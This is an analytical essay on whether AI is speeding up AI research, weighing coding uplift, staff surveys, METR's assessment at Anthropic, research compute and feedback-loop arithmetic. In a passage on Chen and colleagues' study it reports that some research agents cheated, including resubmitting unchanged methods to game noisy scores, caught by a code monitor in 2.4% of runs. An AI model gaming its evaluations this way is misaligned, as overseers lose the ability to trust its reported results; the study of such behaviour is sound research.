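The new code may also be less valuable per line. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may be wordier too. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to roughly 2. However, wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old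 level, and code per person then more than tripled in two quarters.

Finally, researchers might be writing code because it has become fun. Kwa mentions colleagues who built a tool to draw diagrams of a project's tasks, which nobody would have made by hand.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. The model assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true figure could be higher. The estimate is for one researcher's output, and a shortage of compute for experiments would make the effect on overall progress smaller.

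### What researchers say about their own speed

In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks a group of experienced open-source developers could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

Staff at AI companies could be making the same mistake. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. The question was about projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most unimportant extra work. Even so, Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk.

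The developers in the trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 gives about 2.7, which is close to Kwa's estimate. The match is only mildly reassuring, because there is no good reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools. Kwa notes that the developers' inexperience with AI explains part of their result, whereas Anthropic's staff are experienced with it.

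The trial tested models that are now long out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) on a follow-up study concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that the method can no longer reliably measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help a great deal, so the study missed many of the largest gains.

Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If each agent takes two hours on a task that a developer could do in one, a developer running four of them looks half as fast when measured by time per task but finishes twice as much work.

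### Shares of the work

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The word comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does |
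|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

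People still supervise tasks at level 4, so the 26% overstates how much of the research Claude does by itself. But Claude may also do a large part of the other 74%, at levels 2 and 3.

Such a share is hard to convert into a speed-up. If the 26% were a share of people's former working time and supervision took no time, AI would make them only about 1.35 times as productive. Any such share also depends on how the company weights its tasks. Deciding whether to scale up a new training method might take one meeting but can matter more than a month of coding. Epoch AI describes its own ratings as "quite subjective".

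In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

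The definition is fairly loose because it doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is consistent with the definition, but a company could not let such an intern work unsupervised for a week.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total.

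OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. This is partly because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a plan that directs a month of work may fit on a page, while the code to carry it out fills thousands.

Some of OpenAI's more convincing evidence that AI already does research work is that its researchers ask for technical help less often. They post fewer requests in one of the main help channels, and fewer of them attend the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting experiments. One of those teams has ended its office hours to work on other improvements. This evidence doesn't rely on researchers' estimates of their own productivity, but it concerns troubleshooting, not the choice of research goals.

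### Time horizons

Tests can compare AI with people directly by giving both the same task and scoring the results. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. GPT-2's time horizon was only two seconds, while GPT-5's was about three hours.

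METR's estimate of the length of tasks Anthropic's models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, rose from four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. By then, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. Most of the tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, and even an expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026. When a model passes almost every task, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones, and a few lucky successes can raise it a lot.

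A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 blog post about the trend, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 stood out less at 80% reliability, where it fell roughly on the line through earlier models. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at both reliability levels. The 80% level matters more for automation when failures are expensive or hard to notice.

Tasks also don't become more like research just because they take longer. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase without a clear criterion for success. METR's tasks have clear criteria, so even a time horizon of several weeks wouldn't show whether a model could choose a worthwhile project.

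### AI against human researchers

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results show that AI can be superhuman at a well-defined optimisation task, but real training programs have far less waste to remove.

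Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a broader job: reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, inventing training methods, and testing them on a small model. Each attempt could use one GPU for about 30 minutes. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard, while a separate monitor checked their code for cheating.

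The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven failures that had a human proposal, the agents beat the best one after an average of about six hours of work. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

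The comparison favours the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have looked good by chance. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both improved the model's behaviour and preserved its general ability. Few researchers would expect an untested first idea to work, so the human proposals were a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues don't treat the two results as directly comparable.

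More surprisingly, they found that agents given a human researcher's idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that on problems this well defined, agents may not need a person to choose the approach, although people still chose the goal and built the test. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same research literature.

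They also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on only about 2,400 examples brought that version close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. This is a small but literal case of one AI model helping to improve another, although the ten scores measure only part of a model's alignment.

### Research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. Anthropic tested part of this on 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A judge model that was shown how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the person had chosen well, models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.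 If the two kinds of case were equally common, a model's suggestion would win about 42% of the time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated the skill of designing experiments. The model or person being tested described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. Each of the eight AI research tasks allowed 40 hours on one chip. The human baseline for each task was the best attempt by any expert who tried it.

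The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. If this held in frontier research, the model would match the experts' results in less than half the experiment time on the same hardware. Doubling the chips would not have the same effect, because a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, but not more rounds in which to learn from the results.

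Since December 2025, the compute advantage of the best models has doubled every three months. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The models are reaching expert-level results much sooner, but they aren't surpassing those results by a correspondingly larger margin.

AI is weaker at judging which projects to start. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported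 that newer models did no better, with two scoring near 50% and one below it.

As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, that test scores models on whether they agree with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models usually identified the directions a field was about to take but rarely its concrete methods. When experts rated the ideas without knowing which came from AI, the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that these were mostly bad ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

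This comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI, because it compares proposals with published papers, which have already held up through months of experiments. Still, both tests of proposals found the same weakness, which wouldn't show up in the coding figures.

### Why mathematics is only a partial guide

AI's record in mathematics makes this weakness look temporary. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a solution that month to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel cites the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

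Part of this record does apply to AI research. It is now hard to argue, as people used to, that AI can't do original research because it only recombines what others have written. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed an example, found with the AI model Fable, that disproved a long-standing conjecture in algebra. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

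Tao also noted that the example is extremely quick to verify. That is much less common in AI research. Suppose that one idea in a thousand works. If a computer can check each idea in a few seconds, checking a thousand takes about an hour. If each test needs 1% of a company's chips for a month, the company can run 100 tests a month and needs ten months to test all thousand. Better taste that raised the success rate to one in a hundred would save less than an hour in the first case and about nine months in the second. AI can therefore succeed in mathematics despite many bad guesses, but testing bad guesses in AI research takes far more time and computing power.

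The results of AI experiments are also less certain than a correct proof, because a trained model's score varies from run to run and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Some of Chen and colleagues' agents took advantage of this variation by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping that chance would raise its score. Chen and colleagues found cheating of some kind in 2.4% of runs.

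Some AI research does resemble mathematics. A program's speed is easy to measure, and a small model can be trained in minutes. The strongest results above, including the 52-fold speed-up and the victories over human researchers, all come from work of this kind. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback.

It is unclear how much of AI research is like this. Anthropic argues that most of it is, because breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But scaling up is often the expensive step.

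### Signs of full automation

The most direct test of full automation would be for a company to give some research teams' projects entirely to AI for three months and compare the results with those of similar teams that keep their people and have the same budget and chips. Even a holiday would provide some evidence, if research continued at the usual pace while nearly everyone was away.

Without such an experiment, OpenAI's intervention figures would be useful if they covered longer tasks. Agents would have to need no human correction on projects that last months, including on which project to start and when to abandon it. Chen and colleagues found that agents do as well with their own research directions as with human ones, and this would also have to hold on problems where nobody has written a test in advance. But AI would not need to be autonomous on all of Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks,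 because some exist only to help people communicate with each other.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of wages. Both measures could be misleading, because the share spent on wages will fall if a company simply buys more chips, and a company might keep its researchers for safety or legal reasons long after it stops needing them to make progress.

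Faster progress is not a reliable sign of how much AI research AI does, either. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes how much AI speeds up research labour from how much it speeds up progress, because a company short of chips could automate all its research and still improve its models only slightly faster than before.

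## Whether AI progress has sped up, and why

The direct test of the second claim, that overall AI progress has accelerated, is whether models now improve faster than they used to. Figures on code and working hours can't establish this. METR published the most detailed attempt at this test in November 2026, but it covers one company, which removed much of the evidence before publication.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

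For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October, with a workload equal to about 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not request or receive access to the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

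Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Because the index is roughly logarithmic, a doubling of its rate of increase implies a much larger change in how fast effective compute grows. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies the old trend was about 15. If 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, as they do on the public index, effective compute used to grow tenfold a year and now grows more than 80-fold.

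The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, since passing a few more of the hardest tasks could mean a small or large gain in ability. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

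The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates its progress.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them, which is a plausible way for AI to speed up progress. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers reported "signs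 of life".

METR also lists reasons it could be wrong. The true acceleration could be higher if full automation is closer than it appears. It could be lower if non-AI factors still matter more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a speed-up. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes them less useful for measuring the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

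### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

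Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. This is believable, since a list of what sped up a leading AI company would be very useful to its rivals. But the redactions made the work harder to check, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, and METR says they leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

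Readers can examine the AECI graph and dispute the 1.9 figure, but they can't assess the 80% figure in the same way because METR's reasons for it are mostly redacted. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The 80% figure is therefore an informed opinion, and it deserves some weight because METR has seen more than anyone else outside the company.

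METR has reasons to avoid being either too harsh or too lenient. It depends on companies for future access, which harsh criticism could endanger. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

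### A jump or a steeper line

The estimated size of the acceleration depends on where the old trend is assumed to end. In April 2026, Anthropic's data showed a 1.86-fold increase in slope if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and a 4.28-fold increase if it came one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. The second figure was so high because the new line was fitted to very few points, including the unusually capable Mythos Preview.

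Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out the explanation that Mythos was a single leap, with progress at much the same pace before and after it. The public models alone fit that explanation, but the unreleased ones continue to rise steeply from Mythos. Adding the newest models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

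Progress could have both jumped with Mythos and sped up afterwards. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new trend, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. The figure is 1.69 if the new trend starts ten weeks after Mythos became available inside Anthropic, which gives researchers time to benefit from it. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

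These fits use a handful of models, several of them closely related. The graph also seems to include early and finished versions of the same model, which differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Progress has probably sped up by more than a single leap can explain, but this graph isn't precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.6 from one of 1.9.

### Cotra's calculation

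Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, tried to work out what a doubled pace implies about researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the models to the people who build them:

| Step | Speed-up | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | The AECI is right and AI caused most of the change |
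| Algorithms | 2 to 3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, at the start | 4 to 9 times | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute kept growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, today | About 10 times | Ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began |

Suppose training compute hasn't accelerated. To double the growth rate of effective compute, algorithms must then improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR is unsure about both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

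The next step assumes that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If compute stays on its previous trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. These multiples are very sensitive to the exponents. If labour's exponent is a third instead of a half, as OpenAI's spending would suggest, doubling takes 8 times the labour and tripling takes 27 times.

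Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, so a company needs more and more labour just to hold the new pace. Cotra calls her figure of 10 for today very uncertain, and her assumptions could easily give a higher one. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, and the returns to research effort are about 1, holding the new pace would take about 11 times the labour after two months and about 32 times after six.

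A tenfold uplift means that a company progresses as if each researcher had ten working days for every day that passes outside. This is more demanding than hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate work and need meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) uses the same definition and describes even a fourfold uplift as very unlikely when Mythos came out.

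Cotra finds some support for the tenfold figure in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. Kwa estimates a much lower speed-up of about 2.5 times from coding agents in mid-2026. With that estimate, the same steps imply that algorithms would improve about 1.6 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.3 times as fast. The figure for AI as a whole is at the bottom of METR's plausible range, close to the 1.4 METR gets by including every developer.

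The models improved between mid-2026 and October, so each estimate of labour could have been right at the time. But if the true uplift is well below 10, either progress hasn't doubled or something besides AI labour helped double it.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli suspects that research compute was the missing help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this formula, taken from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

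$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

*L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute used for research. In this model, the value of an extra chip depends on how much labour there is per chip. If AI multiplies labour by *K*, chips become scarcer relative to ideas, and if the price of compute stays constant, the company's best choice is to multiply its research compute by *K* too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of exactly *K*. Labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%.

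METR credits 80% of the acceleration to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reassigns 36 of those percentage points to research compute, which leaves 44 for AI labour. The other 20% of the acceleration remains unexplained. Even on Tadepalli's figures, then, compute doesn't account for most of the acceleration, and neither does AI labour.

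METR's statement about training compute may not rule out this explanation. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that companies also spend compute on experiments, on generating data and on models they never release, so research compute could have grown much faster than before while the size of final training runs stayed on trend. One Anthropic researcher told METR that ideas and compute, no longer code, were limiting the work.

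The argument is weakest on the price of chips, because a company that wants more research compute has to buy it or take it from training and customers, and each extra amount probably costs more than the last. In Tadepalli's model, AI labour would get 80% of the joint credit only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the amount of compute doubled. In that case, Anthropic would have made less than a third of the increase in research compute that would be best at a constant price. Tadepalli doubts that a company that constantly debates how to use its compute would have adjusted so little in a year.

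All of this is inferred from incentives. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its researchers used before and after October 2025, and knowing those two figures would help settle the argument more than refining the formula would. But if compute grew in step with labour, a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would need only two to three times the labour, a range that includes Kwa's estimate, rather than Cotra's four to nine times.

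### Why the cause matters

Tadepalli and METR may be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had fewer ideas to test and less reason to buy chips for testing them, so it is fair to credit AI with the whole effect, as Tadepalli suggests METR did. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so the relevant question there is how much faster progress would have become if AI had improved and research compute had not. The answer could be much less than double.

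If AI labour was enough to cause the speed-up, the company needs nothing else to sustain it, because each better model helps to produce the next. If the speed-up also needed a growing supply of chips, it will last only as long as that supply keeps growing faster than before. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their compute faster than the world's total has grown. Once they use a large share of that total, their growth will depend much more directly on how many chips factories can make.

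AI labour could cause a doubling in the pace of progress without the feedback loop being self-sustaining. Suppose that each unit of progress leads to another half unit, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so a loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself settles at twice the old pace, as long as staff and compute keep growing as they did before. More generally, a loop with a strength of *p* below 1, the self-sustaining level, multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − *p*).

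A rough estimate of *p* is possible from the staff surveys, for anyone willing to take them at face value. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and a twelvefold one in October. The AECI rose by about 17 points in that time at the new rate, so labour grew by about 6.7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is 15% more research effort per point if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or 7% if it improves tenfold:

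| Research compute | Loop strength and long-run pace, 15% threshold | Loop strength and long-run pace, 7% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old growth rate | 0.23, or 1.3 times | 0.48, or 1.9 times |
| Grows in step with AI labour | 0.46, or 1.9 times | 0.95, or about 20 times |

The top row gives labour and compute equal weight, as Cotra does. None of these figures is reliable, because the two surveys asked different people different questions and the thresholds come from the public index instead of Anthropic's. But their spread shows that the same employee reports are compatible with both a modest permanent speed-up and a feedback loop close to running away. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing how fast Anthropic's research compute is growing and how fast algorithms were improving before the speed-up.

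### Superintelligence within a year

According to Cotra's subtitle, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends mostly on the compounding. A year at today's doubled pace brings as much progress as two years at the old pace. If the pace doubles again over the course of the year, the total rises to almost three years of progress. If it doubles every six months, the total is a little over four years, and if it doubles every three months, nearly eleven.

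Four years of progress at the old pace is about as much as AI made from late 2021 to October 2025, when it went from models that could barely write a working program to agents that wrote most of Anthropic's code. Another advance of that size might or might not be enough for superintelligence, since nobody knows how many index points that would take. But the pace would keep doubling that quickly only if the loop's strength were above 1, or if AI strengthened the loop by taking over the remaining human tasks within months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding makes the extrapolation harder to dismiss, but it doesn't measure the loop's strength.

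Tom Davidson of Forethought drew a more moderate conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He moved strongly towards earlier dates for automation, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He changed his view on continued acceleration only moderately.

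Davidson's reasoning follows the loop in three stages. First, more capable models added much more research labour than he expected. Second, that labour produced useful research more effectively than the most pessimistic economists predicted, since progress doubled without any acceleration in compute. Third, some of the speed-up came from research paying off better than before, as it did with reinforcement learning, and this slightly strengthens the last stage. He thinks an explosion "still could go either way".

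Tadepalli's reply matters most for the middle stage. If research compute did accelerate, the past year is weak evidence about whether more labour can speed up progress without that acceleration. Even if it didn't, the result rules out only very tight limits on what labour alone can do. Under the formula in the section on experiments, ten times the labour with unchanged compute speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 for every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0. Cotra's two- to threefold range is consistent with all of these values, including those that cap progress at less than six times the old pace.

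### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public data show that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models seem to be the cause, and they arrived in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to help much with research.

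The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to challenge METR's interpretation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The best score on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled, so each company has sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic just started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI and got the same benefit.

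This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It also explains why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies, some of which sped up earlier. OpenAI's slope stayed steep after 2024, so a one-off improvement would not necessarily have worn off by October 2026. METR's reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause are redacted, so readers can't use the public scores to choose between the two explanations.

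Another weakness of benchmarks, dprkay points out, is that people design new ones in response to the latest models, and companies train models with the tests in mind. Either practice could make progress look linear when it isn't.

Counting real discoveries avoids that problem. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to test whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. AI companies don't control these records and can't easily train for them. Of the three fields, algorithms bear most directly on self-improvement, because a faster algorithm can make AI cheaper to train or run. A surge in security flaws found or theorems proved would mainly show that AI has become useful to researchers, not that AI progress has sped up.

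Such counts also give every finding equal weight, so a hundred minor software flaws would outweigh one solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published such a solution three weeks after the note, too late for the note to include it. A count can also rise because more people are looking, or because a company uses a lot of compute on one famous problem, without any change in how fast the models improve.

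### Three patterns to tell apart

An acceleration like the one at Anthropic could be a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old pace from a higher level. It could also be a lasting shift to a faster, steady pace, or the pace could keep rising. Only the last would support the third claim, that the acceleration sustains itself.

Taking METR's estimate as the starting point, the three patterns imply different gains on the AECI from October 2026:

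| Pattern | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, then 15 points a year | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Steady pace of 29 points a year | 7 | 15 | 29 |
| Pace that doubles again over the year | 8 | 17 | 42 |

By spring 2027, it should be fairly easy to tell whether progress has returned to its old pace. Telling a steady pace from a rising one will take most of the year, because in spring the two would still be less than three points apart, not much more than the gap between two versions of the same model.

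A temporary speed-up could look like a lasting one for a long time. *METR Time Horizons* described such a case in early 2026, when the length of tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been raising the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning and couldn't do so indefinitely. For example, a share that rises from 5% to 50% doubles more than three times, but can then double at most once more.

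We can't identify the cause from index scores alone, so the most useful additional data would be Anthropic's quarterly research compute. Tadepalli's explanation would become much less plausible if scores kept rising at 29 points a year after research compute returned to its old growth rate, and more plausible if both slowed together. If nostalgebraist is right, the companies that have already adopted large-scale reinforcement learning won't speed up again. A second doubling at OpenAI, with no new method to explain it, would be hard to reconcile with that view and much more probable if AI is driving the progress.

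Anthropic records when each model becomes available to most of its employees, and those dates are better for the graph than release dates, which also depend on safety testing and marketing. Companies may also slow down on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If Anthropic does so, a flatter line in 2027 won't be evidence that the loop has weakened, and a line that keeps getting steeper would be even more striking.

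## What companies disclose and outsiders can check

Companies use new models in their own research before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could therefore automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify which figures a company must report.

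Outsiders mostly rely on what companies choose to publish, and even well-informed outsiders' estimates can be far off. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR used Anthropic's internal data and estimated a speed-up of about 2 times there.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will respond as its models become more dangerous. The July 2026 version includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises its two conditions:

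1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating AI research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition depends heavily on which earlier rate is used. METR's figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current pace of about 29 index points a year with about 15 in an earlier period, which may have been unusually slow for the company. If its normal pace was 18 points a year, it is now going only 1.6 times as fast.

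An earlier baseline would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. A rate of 15 points after that change implies about 8 before it, and 29 is more than three times that earlier rate. The policy uses the word "fastest" to guard against this choice of baseline, which would count the gains from reasoning models as if automation had caused them.

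The second condition is easier to meet because a plausible cause doesn't have to be the main one. But if Tadepalli is right that research compute caused much of the speed-up, it is unclear whether the condition excludes that part or counts it on the grounds that AI created the need for the extra chips.

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The index alone is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is just above or below 2.

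### One claim from February to November

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already passed most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail.

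The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the probability was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%.

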